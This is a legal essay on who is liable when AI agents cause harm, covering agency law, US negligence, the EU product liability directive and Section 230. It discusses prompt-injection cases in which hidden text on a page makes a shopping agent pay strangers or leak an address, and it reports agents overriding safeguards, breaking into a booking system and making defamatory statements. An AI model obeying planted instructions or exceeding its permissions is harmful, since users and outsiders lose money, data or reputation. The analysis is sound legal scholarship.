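In *AI and Liability* (Schneier on Security, June 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the person or organisation that deploys them, which would make the deployer responsible for what the agents do. He starts from a German ruling against Google over its AI search summaries. He reasons that a company would be liable for errors in summaries by writers it had hired, and would be bound by contracts its human agents signed in its name. If software freed companies from these duties, he argues, they would have a reason to replace people with it even where it did worse work. He accepts that liability might make some uses of AI, such as automated lawyers and doctors, unprofitable.

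This is persuasive for a company that puts a chatbot in front of its customers. It is less clear who has deployed a personal shopping agent, because the operator built and runs the service but the user told the agent to shop. Visa has announced a partnership with OpenAI on agents that make purchases, and Schneier on Security asks, without answering, whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase that a customer did not want.

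The obvious objection to attributing the act to the user is that users cannot supervise what their agents read. An agent may open dozens of pages in a few minutes, and a planted instruction may be invisible even to a user who checks the page. Checking every page would also leave the user little reason to use an agent.

One reply is that an employer's liability does not depend on watching every employee. Employers are liable because they chose to delegate, profit from the work and can insure against mistakes. These reasons apply much better to a business that runs agents every day than to a person buying one boiler part. The law also distinguishes employees from independent contractors, largely by who controls how the work is done. A householder who hires a plumbing firm is not usually liable when the plumber damages a neighbour's flat. Someone who uses a commercial agent is in a similar position,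 because they state the result they want, while the operator decides which tools the agent has, how the software filters pages and when the agent must stop to ask.

Users choose the task, may grant access to an account and can often set a budget. It is fair to attribute to them an act they specifically requested, such as entering a shop that has forbidden agents, but much less fair to attribute to them the agent's response to hidden text that no one had mentioned when they gave it the task.

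Supervision is difficult for companies as well. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* examines AI agents through agency law and the economics of delegation, which studies how to keep workers loyal when they know more about the work than the person they work for. The usual methods are incentives, monitoring and penalties, but Kolt doubts that these will work well on systems whose decisions people cannot interpret and which act at great speed and scale. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and Emergent Liability Issues in LLM-Based Agentic Systems*, also analyse delegation to AI agents as a principal-agent relationship. They look partly to engineering for solutions, including behavioural tests, misconduct detection and mechanisms that stop an agent safely when something goes wrong.

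An operator or a developer can build most of those, but a user cannot. The operator also sees the same attack reach many customers and can change the agent's permissions for all of them. The developer usually does not choose the task or the tools, so the case for treating each act as the developer's own is weaker. A claim against the developer fits better under the rules on negligence and defective products.

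For harm to outsiders, the operator is the best starting point for assigning responsibility, with the user answering for what they specifically asked the agent to do. This is an argument about how courts should extend existing rules. The Ninth Circuit observed that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for such agents. Operators and users can divide the cost by contract, within the limits of consumer law, but an outsider, such as a neighbour whose address the agent leaked, has not agreed to that contract.

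## Negligence and product liability when someone else planted the instruction

After a court has decided whose conduct to judge, a person who has lost money or property still needs a legal ground for compensation. Under negligence law, people must pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Under product liability law, manufacturers must pay for certain harms that defective products cause, and in the EU they are liable even if they took every care.

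The obvious defence for the developer and the operator is that the criminal who planted the instruction caused the loss. This defence is weaker than it sounds under US negligence law, and weaker still under the EU's new product liability rules. However, the EU rules do not cover lost money, which is the most likely loss from a planted instruction.

### Negligence, step by step

A person who sues for negligence in the United States must show duty, breach, causation and loss. Courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, another of the American Law Institute's summaries.

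Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. An agent that orders boiler parts creates such a risk, so the owner of the flooded kitchen should be able to establish a duty. The user who lost €1,400 may not be able to, because US courts recognise no general duty to avoid causing others purely financial loss. There are exceptions, such as for some professional advisers, but a court would normally look first at the contract between the user and the operator.

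Breach means falling short of reasonable care. For a developer, the evidence would concern how it trained and tested the model and what it told operators about the remaining weaknesses. For an operator, it would concern permissions, payment limits and when the agent has to ask for approval. A failed safeguard does not prove carelessness by itself. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how an experimental OpenAI agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs, despite a built-in safeguard that should have made it ask first. A court would want to know how well OpenAI had tested that safeguard.

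Following common practice does not prove that a company was careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, although most tugs had none. An operator that lets its agent make payments without a limit therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors do the same.

Causation starts with whether the harm would have happened anyway. This is easy to answer for an operator that set no payment limit, since a €200 cap would have stopped the payment, but it can be hard for a developer. Suppose better training would have cut the share of planted instructions that the model obeys from 2% to 1.2%. Roughly 60% of the successful attacks would then have succeeded anyway. A US claimant usually has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's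 carelessness, so a careless developer could still win every individual case.

Finally, the claimant must have suffered a loss. If the bank blocks the payment, the user has no negligence claim, however badly the operator designed the agent.

### Whether the stranger's act frees everyone else

Causation has another part, which lawyers call proximate cause or scope of liability. A defendant can argue that someone else's later act, called an intervening cause, broke the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. This argument used to be strong when the later act was a deliberate crime.

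Under section 34 of the Restatement, defendants are liable for the kinds of harm whose risk made their conduct careless, even when another person's independent act helps to cause the harm. For example, leaving the front door of a block of flats without a working lock is careless mainly because of the risk of burglary, so a landlord who does this can't escape liability for a burglary just because the burglar acted independently.

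The same reasoning applies to an operator that lets an agent read strangers' web pages and pay any amount to any account. One of the main reasons to limit such an agent is that somebody may plant an instruction in what it reads. Developers' published failure rates make such an attack foreseeable. It would be odd to excuse the operator because of a planted instruction if it should have guarded against that risk.

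A defendant still has two good replies. It can argue that the harm came from a different risk than the one it failed to guard against. If an operator's only failing was to leave out a payment limit, and the hidden text made the agent publish the user's address, the missing limit had nothing to do with the loss. The defendant can also argue that it took reasonable care and the attack succeeded anyway. This denies breach, and for a careful company it is a much better argument than blaming the attacker.

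A developer that told operators to cap payments might also argue that an operator's failure to do so was an intervening cause. Under the risk approach, the strength of that argument depends on how predictable it was that some operators would ignore the advice. If many do, a developer that sells them a payment tool with no default limit has a weaker case.

Even if a planted instruction does not free the operator from liability, the attacker's share of the blame could reduce what the victim recovers. In some US states, a jury divides responsibility in percentages and each defendant pays only its own part. If the jury assigned 80% to an attacker nobody can find, the victim might collect only 20% of the damages. The Restatement's volume on apportionment recommends instead that a defendant who failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong also pay the wrongdoer's share.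 States differ on whether they follow this rule, which could matter more to a victim than the debate about intervening causes.

By contrast, nobody planted an instruction when the Australian user's agent allegedly broke into the fitness class's booking system. The dispute would therefore be about whether the companies and the user should have foreseen what the agent did by itself.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest how courts might organise the evidence in such cases. They worry that an agent's autonomy shields the people around it by hiding what they intended and could foresee. They therefore propose examining the system's observable features after the event, using its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A graph then maps how people, companies and AI systems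 affected one another, so that a court can divide the blame among developers, companies that adapted the model, deployers and users.

When someone else planted the instruction, a court can usefully examine the agent's safety architecture, including whether the agent had a payment limit, whether it asked before paying a new account, and who could have added either safeguard. Negligence also depends on what the company could foresee. Published attack results are better evidence of that than how the model makes predictions, which is a less convincing stand-in for foresight.

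### What a precaution is worth

US courts sometimes decide whether a missing precaution was careless by comparing its burden with the harm it would have prevented. The classic case is *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

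In an invented example, an operator's agents carry out a million tasks a year and meet a planted instruction in one task out of 10,000, or 100 times a year. If the agents obey 2% of these instructions and each obeyed instruction costs a user €1,400, the expected loss is 100 × 0.02 × €1,400 = €2,800 a year. The operator could add a confirmation step for €500 a year.

| Share of planted instructions obeyed | Expected payments to attackers per year | Expected loss per year | Is a €500 step worth taking? |
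|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | €2,800 | Yes |
| 0.36% | 0.36 | about €500 | Break-even |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | €140 | No |

The calculation assumes the step stops every attack. Some users will approve a payment without reading the request, so the comparison should use only the losses the step would prevent. At the 2% rate, the step pays for itself if it stops about 18% of attacks.

The €500 also has to include the cost to users. If the agent asks for confirmation in every task and each answer takes five seconds, a million tasks take about 1,400 hours of users' time. At €15 an hour, that is more than €20,000, and the precaution fails the test even at the 2% rate. A confirmation step that appears only when a payment exceeds the agreed limit would interrupt very few people. A claimant should propose that version, because the test applies to the specific precaution that the claimant says was missing.

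An average doesn't show how large losses can be in the worst years. A planted text can work on many agents, so one on a popular page might reach 10,000 tasks in a week. Even if the agents obeyed only 0.1% of the time, they would make ten payments and lose €14,000. If the chance of such a campaign were about 2.6% a year, it would justify the €500 that the table's figures do not.

The calculation should also include the false message from the seller's agent, because the confirmation step would catch that too. The developer's calculation differs again, because one improvement to a model protects the customers of every operator that uses it. With 100 operators like this one, the expected loss at the lower rate is €14,000, so a precaution too expensive for any single operator may be worth the cost to the developer.

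Even a precise calculation determines only whether the operator was careless. At the 0.1% rate, one user every ten years loses €1,400, and the operator owes that user nothing because it was sensible not to prevent the loss. The formula also treats a €1,400 loss the same whether the household is wealthy or needs the money for rent. Perhaps for such reasons, juries rarely work with explicit figures, and the Restatement treats likelihood, severity and burden as factors to weigh.

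### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date in May, one day earlier than in the original text. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a product that is substantially modified, including through a software update, counts as new. An operator that gives an existing shopping assistant the power to spend money may well bring it under the new directive.

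Article 4 makes software a product, and recital 13, part of the explanatory introduction, extends this to AI systems and software used over the internet. Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the author of the mistaken repair guide. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

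Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the effect of other connected products, any ability to keep learning, and cybersecurity requirements that matter for safety. Under Recital 32, a security weakness can itself make a product defective. A warning does not make an otherwise unsafe product safe, so a notice that "the agent may follow malicious instructions" would not be enough.

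It is an open question how much resistance to planted instructions people can rightly expect. No developer can offer complete resistance, and a court might decide that the public knows this. But the court could judge the whole agent instead of only the model. It might then accept an agent that sometimes treats a hostile page as reliable, but not if the agent can also act on that page without any check.

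Under Article 11, manufacturers can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That will seldom help with planted instructions, because the exemption does not cover a discoverable defect, even if no one knew how to fix it. Manufacturers also cannot avoid liability by showing that the weakness appeared after launch if it stems from software they still control or from a missing security update. An operator that runs its agent in the cloud normally keeps that control.

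Several companies can be liable for the same damage. An operator that sells the agent under its own name counts as a manufacturer. The model's developer is probably the manufacturer of a component, and tool makers may be too. The victim can claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then seek a contribution from the others. Component makers have a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product. A model developer might use this defence if the operator left out a payment limit. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its importer or authorised representative. None of these companies can use its terms of service to exclude liability to the victim.

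Article 13 settles a question much disputed in US law by providing that a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when that act and a defect together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, which fits the author of a planted instruction fairly well. The claimant must still prove a defect, and a successful attack does not automatically prove one. The victim's own carelessness, such as failing to install an update, can reduce compensation.

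### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Someone whose kitchen has flooded may struggle to do that with only a chat history when the company holds all the records. Under Article 9, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile new documents from its data and present them in an understandable form.

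If the company doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. Recital 46 counts the absence of legally required logging as such a breach, which gives companies a reason to keep records, even ones that might hurt them.

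Courts must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Under Recital 48, which gives AI as an example, the claimant does not have to explain how the system works. This could ease the kind of problem US claimants face against developers, although a company can always try to rebut the presumption.

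### Why the kitchen and the €1,400 come out differently

Only natural persons can recover under the directive, and only for death or personal injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data (Article 6). According to Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

| What the agent causes | Does the directive cover the loss? |
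|---|---|
| A flood in a private kitchen | Yes, if a defect in the agent caused it |
| A €1,400 payment to a stranger | No, the loss is purely financial |
| Deletion of family photos after a planted instruction | Yes, if a defect caused it and restoring them costs money |
| A leak of a customer's address | No, but data protection law may apply |
| A flood in a restaurant's kitchen | No, if the property serves only professional purposes |

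Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small businesses in Austria, that the €500 deductible for property damage also disappears. Someone with minor flood damage can therefore recover the whole repair bill.

The owner of the flooded kitchen still has to show that the software was defective. In the case of the misread source, the agent took the part number from the wrong row of a table. The operator may argue that a wrong part number is only information, which the directive excludes. The owner can reply that the software also misread the table and placed an order, and that recital 13 justifies covering software partly because running it can cause damage. The owner has the better argument, though courts have yet to rule on it. The owner's argument would be weaker if the agent had only recommended the part and the user had bought it.

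One mistake may not make an agent defective, since people do not expect software to be perfect. The owner would do better to argue that an agent marketed for home repairs should compare part numbers with the manufacturer's list before buying anything that could flood a house. If the guide itself was wrong, the owner has almost no other argument, because the agent copied it correctly. If a plumber fitted the part and should have noticed the problem, Article 13 prevents the operator from using the plumber's mistake to reduce its liability. If the owner fitted it carelessly, the owner may receive less compensation.

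The user who lost €1,400 has the stronger evidence of a security defect but cannot recover the loss under the directive. That user must rely on a contract, payment law or national tort law, which treats financial loss very differently across Europe. German tort law generally requires harm to a protected right such as health or property, unless the defendant broke a protective statute or acted with intent, while French law has no general bar on purely financial claims. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

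### National laws

An EU directive takes effect through national legislation, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished legislating. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament later passed its law on October 8 and that the government published it on October 27. Austria had only a ministry's draft on December 4, five days before the deadline.

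Delay in implementation matters because a private person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a person who loses out may have a claim against the state, though that is a poor substitute for suing the operator over a flooded kitchen.

The directive leaves little room for national variation, but Reed Smith identify some. Finland will not let manufacturers use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may help claimants benefit from the presumptions, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

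### Strict liability or negligence?

Strict liability means paying for harm even if the claimant doesn't prove carelessness. The EU directive removes the need to prove carelessness, but the claimant must still prove a defect. US product liability law also has strict rules for some defects, but Haykel reports that US jurisdictions usually classify standalone software as a service, so those rules don't apply to it. This may be changing. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot app proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

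Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed by Axios, thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. The Restatement supports this prediction because it reserves strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky despite reasonable care. Unlike explosives, shopping agents that millions of people use do not fit that description. Calo adds that negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security, even though the norms for AI are not yet settled.

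In the same article, Anat Lior argues that negligence can be proved even when a system is opaque. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the circumstances without studying the car's data. Similarly, if an agent pays an unknown account seven times the user's limit, a court might infer negligence by an operator that could have enforced the limit. The inference is weaker against a developer, because even a carefully trained model sometimes follows planted instructions.

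That last difficulty is the best reason to consider strict liability. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger that agents pose to third parties. In the earlier calculation, an operator that had to pay all the losses would add the €500 step at the 2% rate and leave it out at the 0.1% rate, where it costs more than it saves, just as under a perfectly applied negligence rule. But under strict liability, the unlucky user would get the €1,400 back. Spread over a million tasks, the €140 of expected loss comes to about 0.014 cents per task.

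Strict liability would also spare claimants from proving how often attacks occur and what a precaution costs, which the operator is much better placed to know. But users might take less care, and some would falsely claim that they hadn't authorised a payment. A rare campaign against thousands of agents could bankrupt a small operator, and a developer that releases a model for free can't raise its price to cover claims and has little control over what others build with it.

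A narrow rule would avoid most of these problems. The operator could be strictly liable for payments that exceed a limit the user set, because it can enforce the limit, sees every transaction and can insure against the remaining losses. Negligence is a better standard for developers, at least for payments, because the damage depends heavily on permissions someone else granted. Physical injury to outsiders may justify a stricter rule for developers too, because those victims did not choose the agent and could not have set a limit.

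Haykel considers two alternatives: giving companies immunity from lawsuits in return for measures such as independent audits and disclosure, or creating a no-fault fund to compensate victims quickly. A fund would suit a €1,400 loss, which is too small to justify a lawsuit. Immunity would leave the same user worse off unless it came with compensation.

### Federal policy and bills in the United States

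The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, according to October reporting by Bloomberg that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new regulation.

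Legal experts told Bloomberg that existing law may be inadequate. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own, and it is unclear whether the developer or the business using the model should be held responsible. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, while "no one could be liable under current law". In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) finds a similar gap in criminal law and lists planted instructions among its causes. Krook proposes strict criminal liability for users where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers where the harm is public or systemic.

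The gap is smaller in negligence law, which does not require intent. An operator that carelessly gave an agent too much power can be liable even if only the attacker meant harm. Relying on existing law is therefore easiest to defend for physical damage. It is much less convincing for stolen money, where a court may find that the operator owed the victim no duty of care and never examine the operator's precautions.

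In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft proposal that would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

The Hawley-Murphy bill mainly concerns agents that break into computers, so it would do little for a user whose agent made an ordinary bank transfer on a stranger's instructions. Under Trahan's draft, victims would not have to prove carelessness. But the draft puts the burden on developers, so it could make them liable for an operator's decision to leave out a payment limit.

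## Whether US safe harbours cover agents that use other people's content

In the United States, a safe harbour is a rule that frees an intermediary, even a careless one, from liability for other people's content if it meets set conditions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the broadest, and Section 512 of the Copyright Act, added in 1998, covers copyright claims. Congress wrote both for services such as message boards and search engines, which mostly pass on what other people have written. An agent may also reword that material, draw conclusions from it and spend money based on it.

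### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*) bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a customer posts a false review of a plumber, the plumber can sue the customer but not the review site.

The protection applies under three conditions. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, which broadly means one that gives many users access to a server. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information. The information must come from another "information content provider", a term that covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it. A company that helps to create unlawful content therefore loses its protection even if a customer wrote most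 of it.

An agent that runs on its operator's servers should easily meet the first condition. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, note that a model running entirely on the user's own device might not meet it, but that a small change, such as having the model check the time with a server, would probably be enough to qualify. The harder questions are whether the claim concerns publishing and whose information caused the harm.

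Some claims fall outside Section 230 altogether, including federal criminal prosecutions and claims under intellectual property law.

### Material contribution

The leading case on who created the information is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (9th Cir. 2008). The website matched people with a spare room to people who needed one. To join, users had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and choose their preferences from menus. Housing groups sued for discrimination. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly unlawful content, because it required those answers and used them to decide who saw which listings. The site kept its protection for what users wrote in an open text box.

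The case established the material contribution test, under which a service helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what allegedly makes the content unlawful. The court gave the example of a website that edits a user's message. Correcting the spelling doesn't make the website responsible for the content, but if it removes the word "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork", it is responsible for the resulting libel.

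Roommates.com lost the protection but still won the case, because the same court decided in 2012 that the housing laws did not apply to the choice of a roommate.

### The best argument for immunity

The definition of an interactive computer service includes an "access software provider", a company whose software may, among other things, "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or search, reorganise or translate it. An agent that reads ten repair guides and reports the part number most of them give does many of these things.

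The best argument that Section 230 covers agents is that Congress presumably meant its definition of the companies it protects to have some effect. If digesting or reorganising other people's text always made a company the author of the result, many of the companies in that definition would lose the protection as soon as they used their software.

The argument works for a faithful summary but is much weaker for an invented one. Digesting a text means condensing what is in it, and an agent that reports a part number found in none of the ten guides has added something. The definition also determines only who can claim the protection, which separately requires that somebody else provided the information.

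Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar distinction in 2023, during Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. Henderson and colleagues quote his remark that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting, and "is not protected". The Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the provision as a congressman, also believes it does not protect a company whose chatbot is the speaker, according to Reason.

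### From quotation to new statement

Henderson and colleagues argue that no single answer fits all AI systems. They place AI outputs on a scale from quotation to new statements, according to how closely each output follows someone else's text.

An agent is most likely to be protected when it quotes, because courts have repeatedly protected the short extracts that search engines display under their links. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google extract from a list of Texas court cases showed the words "indecency with a child" just before Colin O'Kroley's name, although they belonged to the previous case on the list. The Sixth Circuit protected Google because it had only reproduced text from the page.

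Even a quotation can mislead badly enough to put the protection in doubt. Henderson and colleagues found that Google once took a website's list of things not to do when someone has a seizure and presented it as the answer to a question about what to do. They think a court might refuse immunity in that case because Google's selection reversed the list's meaning, and the reversal caused the danger.

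Systems that retrieve pages and then write an answer in their own words, as most agents do, fall in the middle. Henderson and colleagues expect courts to ask how much of the answer came from the pages and how much the model generated. The model's share can be large. In a 2023 test that Henderson and colleagues cite, Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences AI search engines produced. Newer systems may well do better, but a single unsupported sentence is enough for a lawsuit.

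A court may also decide that an answer combining several sources is no longer just other people's content. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Eric Goldman, Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) covers a ruling against LiveRamp, a data company that compiled dossiers on people. The court treated the dossiers as LiveRamp's own content because the company was at least partly responsible for creating them.

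A statement that no source contains, such as an invented criminal record, is at the far end of the scale. AI companies might reply that a model only "remixes" what other people wrote. A lawyer for Robby Starbuck, who is suing Google over such statements, argues in the Daily Journal that this defence should fail if the claimant can prove that the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. Proving that for a model's entire training data would be very difficult. It may be fairly easy for an agent, if the operator has kept the few pages the agent read during the task.

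### What courts have decided about AI

The first important rulings concerned advertisements. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued over Facebook advertisements that falsely showed him endorsing cryptocurrency schemes. According to the law firm Finnegan, a federal court in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because Meta's tools had allegedly helped shape the advertisements and increase the response to them.

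*Bouck v. Meta*, which Judge Richard Seeborg decided in the same court on March 24, 2026, went further. The claimants had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the fraudsters had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images for advertisers. 43(B)log's *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) describes a test the judge relied on, in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about earning 10% a week. The tool produced several, including one that promised an escape from living "paycheck to paycheck" through a "proven system". The journalist had supplied none of that language. The judge concluded that Section 230 protects a service when it structures information from its users, but not when it creates the information itself.

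On the same day, the judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about the same kind of fraud. The claimants complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, but did not allege that Meta's AI had written any of them. Taken together, the two rulings make the outcome depend on who wrote the advertisements, at least before that judge.

The claimants in *Bouck* overcame Section 230, but on June 11 the judge dismissed the case because they had brought what was really a federal securities claim under state law. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) points out that the argument that defeated Section 230 also defeated the claim. If Meta had written the false statements, the lawsuit was about Meta's own false statements to investors, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law.

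*Bouck* is therefore a ruling on Section 230 and AI-generated text, but a limited one. The judge assumed the allegations were true, the case ended before anyone tested them, and no appeals court reviewed the point. No court appears to have decided how Section 230 applies to a chatbot's answer or an agent's summary of retrieved pages.

One reason is that AI companies have avoided the question. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and its answer falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won in May 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Georgia court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent.

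Google did not rely on Section 230 either when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's claim that its AI had falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. On July 24, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) let the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, continue. Google had cited *Walters*, but Adams noted that OpenAI won that case only after both sides had gathered evidence, including evidence about the warnings. Starbuck also alleged that he had told Google about the problem before the statements at issue appeared. Character.AI, a chatbot company, also did not invoke Section 230, which an expert quoted in Fortune (2025) sees as a sign that the defence is probably not valid. That may be right, though a company might also prefer to win on other grounds than risk a precedent against the whole industry.

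*Wolf River Electric v. Google* is closer to the problem of retrieved content because it concerns AI summaries of search results. Wolf River, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the company alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading a false claim in Google's AI output that the state's attorney general had sued it. The case still appears to be pending, with no reported ruling on Section 230. The Munich court that ruled against Google over its AI summaries applied different law.

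### Whether choosing a source counts as speaking

An agent chooses which pages to use before it quotes or summarises anything. US courts disagree about whether such a choice is the company's own speech.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a choking "challenge" from a video TikTok had recommended to her. The Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not bar the claim. The court suggested that the result might have been different if she had found the video through a search.

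A New York appeals court reached the opposite result in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), where families of victims of the racist murders at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 alleged that social media recommendations had radicalised the gunman. A divided court held that Section 230 barred the claims, according to Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect* (2025). Goldman's *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (2026) reports that New York's highest court has since ruled for the platforms as well. In a brief to that court, the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) proposed a middle position, under which recommendations would be immune unless they contribute materially to the illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech.

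An agent's choice of a repair guide falls between a recommendation and a search. The user asked for a boiler part, which looks like a search, but never saw the other guides. If courts followed *Anderson* strictly, an operator might be answerable even for an accurate quotation because its agent picked that page. The Knight Institute's reading would be better for agents that only provide information, because picking a page with an honest mistake in it does not make the page any less accurate.

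### A payment is not a publication

All these disputes are about words, but an agent can also make payments or delete data. Section 230 bars claims that treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and it is hard to see how either act could be publishing. When an agent sends €1,400 to a stranger, the user's complaint is about the lost money, not about anyone's reputation or beliefs.

Henderson and colleagues leave agents' actions out of their analysis for this reason, describing them as conduct rather than speech. Courts have drawn the same distinction in cases about older services:

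- In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not stop a city from forbidding websites to process bookings for unlicensed holiday homes. The rule applied to transactions, and the sites could leave the listings up.
- In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court let a woman sue Amazon over an exploding laptop battery from another seller, because her claim rested on Amazon's own role in the sale. The reasoning may also matter for marketplaces that sell tools for agents.
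- In *Maynard v. Snapchat*, Georgia's courts allowed a claim over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged fast driving.

Massachusetts's highest court took a similar approach in April 2026 when it let the state sue Meta over Instagram features that allegedly keep children using the app compulsively (Crowell & Moring, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*).

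An operator could object that everything an agent does starts with something it has read. If the only way to prevent the payment was to screen strangers' pages, the operator would say, the claim is about failing to filter content, which is what publishers do. Courts do consider the substance of a claim as well as its label. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of a negligence case against Meta over posts that allegedly incited violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, because the harm came from third-party content, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026).

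The objection fails if the missing precaution had nothing to do with content. The €200 payment limit works without anyone reading a web page. A claim that the operator should have filtered out the planted instruction is more vulnerable to the objection, although the filter would control what enters the agent's context without removing anything from public view. A careful claimant will therefore base the case on the missing payment limit.

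Plaintiffs can also get around Section 230 by suing over a company's promises. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230* discusses *Calise v. Meta* (2024), in which Facebook users sued over fraudulent advertisements. The court allowed the contract claims because a company that makes a promise takes on a duty separate from its role as a publisher. It held that Section 230 barred the negligence claim. An operator that tells users its agent will never exceed their budget has made that kind of promise.

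Much of Section 230's usefulness lies in ending lawsuits early, and that benefit has shrunk in the western states. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a court refuses to dismiss a case under Section 230. An operator with a good defence might therefore have to hand over its records and prepare for trial before a higher court considers that defence.

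### The four cases

| Case | Did someone else provide the harmful information? | Does the claim concern publishing? | Is the operator protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | Yes, the guide's author | Only if the agent just reported the part number | Probably for a report, probably not for a purchase |
| Misread source | Probably not, because the agent matched the wrong number to the boiler | Only if the agent just reported the part number | Probably not |
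| Planted instruction | Yes, the person who hid the text | No, it concerns a payment | Probably not |
| False message | Yes, the seller's side | No, it concerns a payment | Probably not |

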